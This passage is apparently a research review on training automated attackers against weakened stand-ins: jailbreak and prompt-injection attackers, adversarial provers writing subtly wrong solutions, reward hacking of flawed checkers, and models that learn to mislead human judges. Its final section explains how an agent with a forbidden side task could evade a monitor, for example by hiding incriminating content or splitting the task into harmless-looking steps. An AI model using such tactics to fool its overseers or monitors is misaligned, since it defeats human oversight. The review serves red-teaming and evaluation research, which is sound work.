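The most useful finding for developers who train attackers is that success against an unprotected stand-in is a poor predictor of success against a protected target. The stand-in needs to share weaknesses with the real target, and one that is slightly harder to attack may share more of them. The prompt-injection attacker that began with GPT-5-nano instead of GPT-4o-mini may have benefited similarly, though no one has measured whether those models share weaknesses.

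The image studies can't show whether practice on a weak target helps an attacker overcome a cold start. PGD uses the gradient, which gives it a direction to move even when every attempt so far has failed. An attacker trained on rewards of 1 and 0 gets no direction from failed attempts, so it needs a few early successes.

A computed perturbation is also much narrower than a learned strategy, because it changes only one image. Transferring it is like pasting the exact text of one prompt injection into a task for a different model, whereas a trained attacker can write new text for each task. Smoothness and gradient similarity don't apply directly to text either, since they describe small continuous changes, such as changing a pixel value by 4/255, and words are discrete.

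Transfer rates from image attacks can therefore be a misleading guide to language models. Attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled its robust version 0.4% of the time at the small budget, but an attacker trained only on undefended Llama 3.1 8B beat the defended version of that model in 43% of test cases.

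## Answer-writing models trained against small checkers

Sometimes the safeguard is a person or model that judges a piece of work before anyone relies on it. An attacker gets past this judge with a convincing wrong answer. People are too slow and expensive to score the many thousands of answers that reinforcement learning needs, so a small language model can take their place during training. The small model is then a weakened version of the real target, the human judges.

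In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this arrangement to make answers easier to check. They had found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging such solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The attacker supplied hard examples for training the checker. Its effect on people was a side question, and the evidence on it is much thinner than on the main question.

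### Two writers and a checker

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) estimates whether they are correct. Kirchner and colleagues took both from the GPT-4 family. In their main experiment, the checker had received a thousandth of the writer's pretraining compute. A single writer played two roles, one helpful and one adversarial, depending on its instructions. Each round went as follows:

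1. Train the checker to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The examples come from the untrained writer and from the writers of earlier rounds.
2. Assign the writer a role at random and have it write several solutions to a problem whose answer is known.
3. In the helpful role, reward correct solutions that the checker scores highly. In the adversarial role, reward wrong solutions that it scores highly.
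4. Stop when the adversarial writer's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful writer's correct ones. Add the new solutions to the checker's examples, reset both models and start the next round.

The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above or below its group's average. Suppose the adversarial writer produces four solutions whose scores differ from the average by +2, +1, −1 and −2. If the first is wrong and the second is correct, the first earns 2 and the second earns −1. The other two earn −1 each, whether or not they are correct. Because the checker gives a score and not just a verdict, rewards can differ even when it would reject all four solutions. This makes a cold start less likely than with rewards of 1 and 0.

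Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized the assigned role, with a fixed penalty whenever the adversarial writer gave a correct solution or the helpful writer gave a wrong one. This worked worse than the main reward. The two roles stayed easy to tell apart by style, so the checker could probably identify the adversarial writer without finding its errors. With the main reward, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly better than chance in the last round.

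The paper proves that an idealised version of the game ends with a checker that nobody can fool. In this version, the checker commits to a way of scoring, and the writer then responds as well as it can. The argument resembles the one for self-play and also assumes that the writer can find every possible solution.

### How far the checker improved

The adversarial writer needed more training steps in each successive round to match the helpful writer's scores. Sharing one network between the two roles could have caused this, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that played only the adversarial role, using three different rewards. These attackers also took longer to beat checkers from later rounds.

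Larger checkers were harder to beat. When the checker had a hundredth of the writer's compute, no attacker found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attacker kept succeeding until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were far from a complete test.

Training went similarly for checkers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the writer's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A checker as large as the writer didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small checker can't verify solutions at all, and that a writer can easily predict the mistakes of a checker much like itself. They can't rule out poorly chosen training settings in either case.

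### Whether people were fooled too

The main human test used 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four whose accuracy was indistinguishable from chance, which left 15,983 judgments. The contractors judged the helpful writer's solutions more accurately and quickly as training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct.

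That test included no adversarial solutions. People saw those only in an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had one minute per solution. Their accuracy on adversarial solutions was "comparatively high" but fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues plot this fall but don't state its size in the text. They call the pilot "potentially flawed" because the contractors judged the rounds in order over a month. They also mention the fall in the abstract, but without this warning.

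The fixed order could have biased the result in either direction. If the contractors improved with practice, the true effect was larger than the measured one, but if they grew tired or careless, that could explain the whole fall in accuracy. The same pilot included solutions from a writer that had no assigned role and was rewarded only for a high score. The contractors' accuracy on those solutions didn't change significantly over three rounds. Fatigue should have lowered it too, which suggests that the adversarial solutions became harder to judge, but with only ten contractors the evidence is weak.

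Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate small portions of the adversarial solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. Evidently, the solutions had become sound except for a small flaw, which a person with one minute to check the solution could easily miss.

The attacker in each round started from the same model, so later attackers differed mainly in facing a more robust checker, though they also tended to train for longer. If the fall in human accuracy is real, a more robust small checker led to errors that fooled people more often. This would resemble the image attacks that transferred better from slightly robust classifiers than from ordinary ones. The fall would not show how much training added to the effect of the instructions, since a large model told to write a subtly wrong solution may fool some people without any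 training.

A study without an adversarial role gives better evidence that training a model against an automatic judge can lead it to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models in the ordinary way to earn high ratings. After this training, people with three to ten minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming tasks. The models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. For the questions about texts, however, the reward was based on human preferences between chatbot answers, so it is less surprising that the models learned to convince people than it would be if the reward had come from a checker trained only to recognise correct mathematics.

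### Stronger checkers

Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers for each size of checker. They don't report testing the attacker trained against the smallest workable checker on the larger ones, which would have measured direct transfer using models they already had. The pilot with people can't replace that test, because they judged under a strict time limit, which makes a capable judge much weaker.

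The lowest GPT-4 rating stayed low in every round, which Kirchner and colleagues interpret as a flaw that GPT-4 could detect. A strong model reading a solution piece by piece might therefore have caught most of the errors that the small checker missed. Testing this would require knowing what share of wrong solutions the strong model caught and how many correct ones it rejected by mistake.

A checker might be harder to fool if it can ask questions over several rounds. *Trust but Verify* (2026) calculates that if a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. With q = 0.3 and five rounds, that is 0.24%. This assumes the rounds are independent, but a trained attacker would look for a story that survives all of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption and allows for mistakes by the checker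 and by an honest writer. But more rounds don't help a checker that lacks the necessary knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, *Trust but Verify* found that the checker's verdicts were close to chance.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

According to OpenAI, the helpful writer, which was trained to produce checkable solutions, gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in a checkable form. Kirchner and colleagues had earlier suggested this division.

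Kim and Lee used open models, with Llama 2 7B as the writer and Qwen2 1.5B as the checker. They compared their method with a partial reproduction of the original game. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Trained only to solve | 57.0 |
| Solver with separate rewriter | 56.9 |
| Original game, reproduced | 22.3 |

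The 22.3% isn't a fair estimate of how much accuracy the original method loses, because the reproduction used a different training algorithm, gave the adversarial writer the correct answer, and started with a much less accurate writer. Kim and Lee stopped in round 4, after the adversarial writer failed to reach the helpful writer's score in eight passes through the data. As in the original study, the adversarial writer could no longer find errors that the checker would accept.

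They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. In their example, the honest rewriter's final version gives the right total for two numbers but leaves out the step that adds them.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a checker on single steps instead of whole solutions. An attacker changes one step of a correct solution. It earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the checker accepts it, 0 if the checker catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Both models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and they take turns training. Half of the checker's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and past attackers.

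This checker improved against an attacker of its own size, unlike the equal-sized checker in the original study. The task was narrower, and the models kept their progress instead of starting again each round, but no experiment isolates the reason. When the checker guided other models through mathematics problems, Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier checker, but their printed averages don't match the individual scores. A simple average over the five benchmarks gives gains of 1.8 to 2.9 points, depending on the model being guided. The researchers didn't test whether the attacker's errors also got past other checkers or people.

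### Checkers with known faults

It is usually hard to tell how much a model has learned about its task and how much about its checker, because there is no perfect checker for comparison. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with an exact checker. A model with 4 billion parameters explains why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request, and a program works out exactly which reasons mattered in each of 124,416 possible situations. The researchers trained the model against deliberately weakened checkers while scoring every answer with the exact one.

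The table compares each weakened checker's error rate, measured before training, with the model's exact score on new policies after training. The error rate is how often the checker preferred the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The model's score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Checker used in training | Prefers the worse explanation (%) | Exact score after training |
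|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 3.0 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Overrates explanations, one version | 13.2 | 0.692 |
| Overrates explanations, another version | 20.8 | 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4 | 0.714 |

The model finished with apparent scores of 0.974 and 0.940 against the two checkers that overrated explanations, while its true quality fell. Nobody had told it to mislead the checker. The checker that scored only the decision did less damage despite its higher error rate, because it soon gave every attempt full marks, which left no difference in reward to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps.

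A weakened checker that still ranked explanations correctly did little or no harm. The kind of weakness therefore mattered more than weakness itself, and the researchers could measure it without training a model. In all ten further runs, which used different models and settings, training against the worse of the two overrating checkers gave a lower exact score than training against the exact checker. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven runs, but its size varied too much to predict.

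An adversarial reward can expose faults that ordinary training leaves partly hidden. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a word game in which a model gives a clue that should lead its partner to as many good words as possible before a bad one. One simulated judge ignored half of the bad words. After ordinary training, this judge gave the model an average score of 4.22, but the true score was 2.78. With an added adversarial reward for fooling the judge, the judge's score was 4.00 and the true score was only 1.73. When a second model pointed out possible mistakes to the judge, the adversarial reward lowered the true score only from 2.95 to 2.87. The second model's help didn't correct a different judge, which looked at every word but gave some bad ones too little weight.

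### What proof checkers leave to people

The original study used school problems because their answers were known. For much harder mathematics, AI systems can now write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. A persuasive style has no effect on such a program. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) points out that people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its authors say.

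In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with machine-checked proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, 379 times the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people had to read. But those statements relied on 218 new definitions rather than ones mathematicians had already vetted, and four weeks later, experts were still disputing whether one of them meant what OpenAI intended. An answer-writing model trained against a proof checker could mislead people only through the statements and their definitions, which are judged by experts who have weeks to read them rather than contractors who have 45 seconds.

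## What decides whether practice on a weaker target carries over

Researchers have weakened targets in many ways, and few studies measured the same thing. The table lists the main cases, but success rates in different rows are not comparable because the tasks, judges and numbers of attempts differ.

| Case | Easier or weaker target | Training ended on the real target | Unseen targets tested | Run without the weak stage | Result |
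|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parashar and colleagues, puzzles | Easier problems | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | 32.9% of hardest Blocksworld problems solved; 0.0% without |
| Wang and colleagues, Go | Earlier checkpoints, then less search | Yes | Yes | No | 95.7% of games won at 4,096 visits |
| *Auto-RT*, chat models | One degraded copy, used alongside the real target | Yes | No | Yes | 29.2% average success; 21.8% without |
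| *Jailbreak-R1*, chat models | Three degraded copies | No | Yes | Reward curve only | 65.2% average success |
| Wen and colleagues, prompt injection | Undefended model, used alongside the real target | Yes | Yes | Yes | 98% against Meta-SecAlign-8B; reward near zero without |
| Yin and colleagues, prompt injection | Series of less robust models | Yes | Yes | Yes | 45.0% against Terra in ten attempts; 0.0% without |
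| Yun and colleagues, chat models | Target before patching | No fixed target | Yes | Yes | 28.1% against targets patched with the ordinary attacker's prompts |
| OpenAI, self-play | Defenders still in training | No fixed target | Yes | Mentioned without figures | More successes than human testers against GPT-5.1 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, chat models | None | Yes | Yes | This was one | From nearly 0% to between 71% and 79% |
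| Zhang and colleagues, images | Stand-in with less protection | No | Yes | Does not apply | 22% against a robust target; 70% with an equally protected stand-in |
| Kirchner and colleagues, answer checking | Small checker in place of people | No | Ten people | No | People judged wrong answers less accurately |

Five of these studies compared training with easier tasks or weaker targets to training without them, and all five found a benefit in the result shown. But training in all five also included the hardest problems, the real target, or increasingly strong versions of it. These studies are evidence that a weak target can give an attacker a useful start. The evidence for direct transfer comes mostly from studies without such a comparison.

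### An illustration with two attacks

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why some weak targets prepare an attacker and others don't. Suppose an attacker knows two methods. Attack A is like the firm order in the exercise example, and attack B is like the subtler paragraph.

| Attack | Share of the untrained attacker's attempts | Success on weak target | Success on middle target | Success on real target |
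|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Anything else | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks that are easier to find may be useless against the real target. Wang and colleagues point out that a Go program trained by self-play has usually already met the easy exploits and learned to resist them.

Suppose also that training happens in rounds. In each round, the attacker makes a large number of attempts and then learns to copy the successful ones, in the proportions in which they occurred. If p is an attack's share of attempts and s is its success rate, B's new share is

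p_B s_B / (p_A s_A + p_B s_B)

In 1,000 attempts on the weak target, the untrained attacker uses A 100 times, succeeding 90 times, and B 10 times, succeeding 4 times. After one round of training, B's share of attempts rises from 1% to 4.3% (4 out of 94) because the attacker no longer makes the other 890 attempts, which were useless. B's share then shrinks, because each further round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 4/9.

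The table shows the attacker after different amounts of training. The last two columns give the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures.

| Training so far | Share of B | Success on weak target | Informative groups, middle target | Informative groups, real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| One weak round | 4.3% | 87.9% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
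| Three weak rounds | 0.9% | 89.6% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Ten weak rounds | 0.003% | 90.0% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| One weak round, then one on the middle target | 100% | 40% | 83% | 34% |

Practice on the weak target helps at first but does harm if it goes on too long. The last nine weak rounds add about two percentage points to the success rate on the weak target but cut B's share by a factor of about 1,400. With only 1,000 attempts per round, the attacker would average less than one success with B by the sixth round, so it could lose B altogether.

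The middle target rewards only B, so one round there is enough to remove A. The attacker then does much worse on the weak target than before, but it is far better prepared for the real one. Similarly, the Go attackers could no longer beat old checkpoints that they had beaten early on.

GRPO changes an attacker more gradually than this rule does but has a similar turning point. Once the average success rate on the weak target passes 40%, attempts with B earn less reward than the average, so training makes B less likely.

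The middle target also accounts for most of the reduction in attempts. Suppose the attacker needs to learn from 20 successes with B at each stage. Training directly on the real target then takes about 40,000 attempts, because only one in 2,000 succeeds. Training in stages takes 7,750 attempts, with 5,000 for a single weak round, 2,350 for the middle target and 400 for the real one. Skipping the weak target and starting on the middle one takes 10,400. After ten weak rounds, the middle target alone would take more than three million.

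Training on the weak and real targets together doesn't solve the problem if the attacker earns one point for each target it beats. A then earns 0.9 points per attempt on average, and B earns 0.45. If the middle target replaces the weak one, A earns nothing and B earns 0.25. This may be why joint training worked when Wen and colleagues attacked GPT-5 and used GPT-5-mini as the easy target, but failed when they attacked Luna and Terra and used the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

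The success rates of real attacks can change. An attacker can improve the wording of B, discover a third attack, or use the weak target to learn something that every attack needs, such as how to name the right tool with the right details. The calculation ignores these possibilities, so it shows how a weak stage can fail but not how often that happens.

### Shared weaknesses

An attack learned on a weaker target can work on the real one only if both share the weakness it exploits. Related models often share weaknesses. OpenAI collected attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT versions that had not taken part in that training. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, as would be expected if each new version kept some of the old weaknesses and lost others.

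An attacker trained on one target can fail against another that has the same weakness. Human players have used the ring attack to beat the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so all five have the weakness. But the attacker trained against KataGo seldom beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, because it had learned to exploit the weakness only in KataGo.

In the two-attack example, the weak target has every weakness of the real one, as *Auto-RT* assumes of its degraded copies. Training on the weak target for a long time still leaves the attacker ineffective against the real one, because the weak target has an extra weakness that earns the attacker more reward. A developer therefore needs to know which attacks earn the most reward on the weak target, as well as whether it has the real target's weaknesses.

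Practice may also help when the two targets share no weakness, if it teaches a general skill. For example, practice against checkpoint 39 may have taught the Go attacker to capture stones.

The usual way to look for shared weaknesses is to try the same attacks on both targets, which is difficult in a cold start because no attack works on the real one. Examining the network's internal activity might offer another way. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a ring position with its activity on a position that differed by one stone and had no ring. A few channels in one layer reacted very differently to the two positions. Training KataGo against the ring attack changed the activity of the same channels. A developer could check whether such channels in a weakened copy still react as they do in the original, though this requires at least one known example of the weakness.

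### Small steps

Adding Luna as a stage before Terra made the attacker far more successful. This suggests that the steps between targets should be small, but it is hard to say what counts as small.

The difference in the targets' overall strength can't explain whether practice carries over. When Wang and colleagues added the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the new version won 456 of 1,000 games against the old one, so the two were about equally strong, yet the passing attacker never beat the new version. Some large changes of target were much easier for an attacker. The attacker trained on OpenAI's models did better against a DeepSeek model it had never encountered than against Terra.

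Adding steps to a curriculum doesn't always help. In Go, a curriculum of 17 successive networks produced a weaker attacker than training against one network with increasing search. Bullwinkel and colleagues successfully trained an attacker without any intermediate steps, even though it almost never succeeded at first. Much of that early failure came from the attacker's own refusals.

A better measure of the step is how often the current attacker beats the next target. In the two-attack example, this is B's share of attempts multiplied by B's success rate. Yin and colleagues measure it directly by running the frozen attacker on the next target. The measured rate will be low if the next target blocks B or if the attacker has stopped using it.

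A developer whose attacker never succeeds against the real target can't tell from that test alone whether it needs an easier target or just more attempts. The untrained attacker in the example sometimes uses B, but it would still have a 41% chance of no successes in 1,800 attempts. After ten rounds of training on the weak target, it would almost certainly have none, and after training on the middle target, it would have about 90.

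An attacker may sometimes not need to practise on a weaker model. AgentDyn's standard fixed attack succeeded in 3.6% of cases against the Qwen model with the SecOPD defence, while the untrained attacker failed in all 5,600 attempts. An attacker that began by writing variations on the standard attack might have succeeded at once. This would not have worked everywhere, because the fixed attack never succeeded against the other five models outside the GPT-5.6 family.

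### Retained variety

The two-attack example suggests that the attacker has to keep trying B even when A is rewarded more. Several methods encourage this by rewarding attempts that differ from one another. *Jailbreak-R1* reports that over the stages of training, its attacker's success rate generally rose and its attacks became less varied. The version trained without imitation produced less varied attacks than the full version on all eight models, and was less successful on average. This doesn't show that variety made the full version more successful, because imitation also taught it attacks that had worked before.

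*Auto-RT* offers more direct evidence from its second round of attacks, after the researchers had defended each target against the first. In this round, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 14% of the time on average across ten target models. Adding the degraded copy raised this to 36%. Adding only the early check, which penalises repetition and requires no weakened target, also gave 36%, as did using both.

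With either addition, the average success rate was higher after the defence than before it, so something else about the second round, such as further training, may have contributed.

Variety in an attacker's strategies seems to matter most when the target changes. The same researchers compared Auto-RT with AutoDAN, which starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and improves them by repeatedly mutating them and selecting the best. AutoDAN's strategies were far more alike, but they succeeded 55% of the time in the first round, compared with 38% for Auto-RT. After the defence, AutoDAN's success rate fell to 18%, while Auto-RT's stayed at 38%. An attacker with one good method can beat a fixed target, as the ring attacker did in Go, but it may fail once the developer blocks that method.

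The comparison with AutoDAN also shows that an attacker can get early successes without a weakened target. It can start from the many attacks people already know, though this is less useful against a model whose developer has trained it on those attacks.

It is hard to tell whether an attacker has kept its variety. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could score as very different on the usual measure, which compares the meanings of sentences, and still concentrate on a few kinds of harm. So they also counted how often two prompts belonged to different categories. By that measure, their attackers' variety stopped growing after about five rounds.

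A bonus that holds B at 1% of attempts during ten weak rounds prevents the worst outcome, but it leaves the attacker no better prepared for the real target than it was at the start. Saving copies of the attacker throughout the weak stage may be more useful, because a developer could test each copy on the next target to find the best one. In the example, that is the copy saved after the first round.

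### A final stage on the real target

In the two-attack example, the attacker that finishes on the middle target succeeds in 5% of single attempts on the real one, and at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. Further training can't improve this because B's success rate is fixed, but real attackers do improve. When Yin and colleagues continued training on Muse-Spark-1.2, the share of GitHub cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded rose from 46.7% to 100%. The curriculum had given this attacker only a rough version of what eventually worked.

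However, several attackers did well without this stage, including the *Jailbreak-R1* attacker against GPT-4o and the ring attacker against KataGo, even when KataGo searched much deeper than it had during the attacker's training. The stage is also impractical with some targets, such as human judges.

Training on the real target can also make the attacker narrower, as OpenAI reports for attackers trained on fixed defenders. A developer who wants to know how robust a particular safeguard is should finish training the attacker on that safeguard. For an attacker meant for many future models, finishing on a mixture of strong targets seems better, though no published comparison shows by how much.

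The final stage matters most when an attacker fails. If an attacker trained only on weak targets never beats the real target, the real target may be robust, or the attacker may need only one or two more training stages to beat it, as the attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano did with Terra.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of the studies in the table combines all the controls needed to tell these explanations apart. A sound experiment would use a strong target that the untrained attacker almost never beats, and would train attackers in five ways:

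1. on the real target from beginning to end;
2. on a degraded copy of the real target, then on the real target;
3. on an unrelated weak model, then on the real target;
4. on a version of the real target that keeps its whole defence but uses less computation, then on the real target;
5. on the real target from beginning to end, after first imitating known attacks.

The three weakened targets have to be equally easy for the untrained attacker to beat. Otherwise, a difference in results between the degraded copy and the unrelated model could just reflect how strong each one is. The comparison of GPT-5-nano with GPT-4o-mini in *Climbing the Hill* had a similar problem.

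Every run should use the same total compute, including the weak stages and the target's replies. A direct run that is only as long as the curriculum's last stage is an unfair control. A curriculum with three stages of 30,000 attempts uses 90,000 in total. With the numbers from the two-attack example, a direct run of 90,000 attempts would get about 45 successes on the real target, while one of 30,000 would get about 15 and could fail to learn B even if the longer run succeeds. Researchers should also report queries to the real target separately, since a curriculum that uses more compute overall may still cost less money if its early targets are less expensive to query.

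Each method needs several runs with different random seeds, because finding the first useful attack is partly luck. Suppose all three runs with a weak stage succeed and all three without it fail. If the weak stage made no difference, the three successes would still all fall in the same group one time in ten. With five runs in each group, the chance of such a split falls below one in a hundred.

The length of the weak stage should also vary. The two-attack example predicts that as the weak stage gets longer, success on the real target rises and then falls, while success on the weak target keeps rising. If this decline never appears, attackers don't lose their better attacks in the way the example assumes.

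The researchers should test every attacker on the real target before and after the final stage, to distinguish direct transfer from a useful starting point for the final stage. They should then test it on safeguards not used in training: a later version of the real target, a model from another company, and the real target behind a separate filter. The filter matters because an attack that beats a chat model may not beat the whole product. *Jailbreak-R1* acknowledges that safety classifiers can easily detect its attacks, and OpenAI warns that its tests overstate real attackers' success because they leave out protections outside the model.

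The tests should also record whether the target still does its job. Sol, for example, completed 75% of its users' tasks while under attack, so it didn't resist simply by refusing to work.

If practice on the degraded copy prepares attackers better than practice on the unrelated model, shared weaknesses are probably the reason. If both work equally well and better than training directly against the full safeguard, early successes and general skills matter more. If the directly trained attackers catch up, practice on a weaker target did not reduce the training needed. If the attackers that imitated known attacks do best, the main difficulty was a lack of initial knowledge, and weakening the target was unnecessary.

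The full experiment requires 25 training runs, which would be very expensive against a leading commercial model. Researchers could run it first on open models, where they can also make the degraded copies themselves.

### Weakened monitors

Developers also use trained attackers to evaluate monitors that watch an AI agent's actions and flag suspicious ones. Here the attacker is usually the agent itself. It has an ordinary job and a forbidden side task, and it succeeds if it completes both without being flagged.

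An attempt can fail because the agent can't do the side task or because the monitor catches the agent, and a weaker monitor helps only with the second. Suppose the agent completes the side task in 1% of attempts and the monitor misses half of those. The success rate is 0.5%, and switching the monitor off would only double it. The developer should make the side task easier instead.

If the monitor is the obstacle, the gentlest way to weaken it is to raise the score above which it flags a run. Suppose it gives every run a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and normally flags anything above 20. If the developer raises this limit to 80, every run that would pass the real monitor also passes the weakened one. But a run that scores 70 earns as much reward as one that scores 10, so the attacker may stop improving at 70. The developer can lower the limit in steps, or give more reward for lower scores.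 Rewarding lower scores lets attempts earn different rewards even when the real monitor would flag them all, as with the checker that scored mathematical solutions.

A smaller model used in place of the real monitor may rank runs differently, and training will then favour attacks that the smaller model scores as less suspicious than it should. The developer can test for this by having both monitors score the same runs. Agreement matters most on the harmful runs that the real monitor scores as least suspicious, since successful attacks will be among them. The two monitors could agree well overall and still disagree on these runs, because most runs may be easy to judge.

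The weakened monitor should also see the same information as the real one. If it can't see the output of commands, the attacker can learn to put anything incriminating there, where the real monitor will catch it at once. If the weakened monitor judges each action separately, the attacker is rewarded for splitting the side task into harmless-looking steps, which prepares it poorly for a real monitor that reads the whole run.

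False alarms also need a fixed limit, because a monitor that flags everything is impossible to beat but useless. If people have time to review 1% of honest runs, a smaller monitor should flag about 1% of honest runs too. Otherwise, it could be stricter than the real monitor and leave the attacker with no successes.

Even when the weakened monitor meets all these conditions, the attacker may fail against the real one because it is a poor attacker. The developer can test for this, much as Zimmermann and colleagues did with image classifiers, by copying the real monitor and adding a deliberate gap, such as one kind of harmful action that the copy never flags. The attacker should train on this copy after the same practice and with the same budget as in the real evaluation. If it doesn't find the gap, its failure against the real monitor is no evidence that the monitor works.
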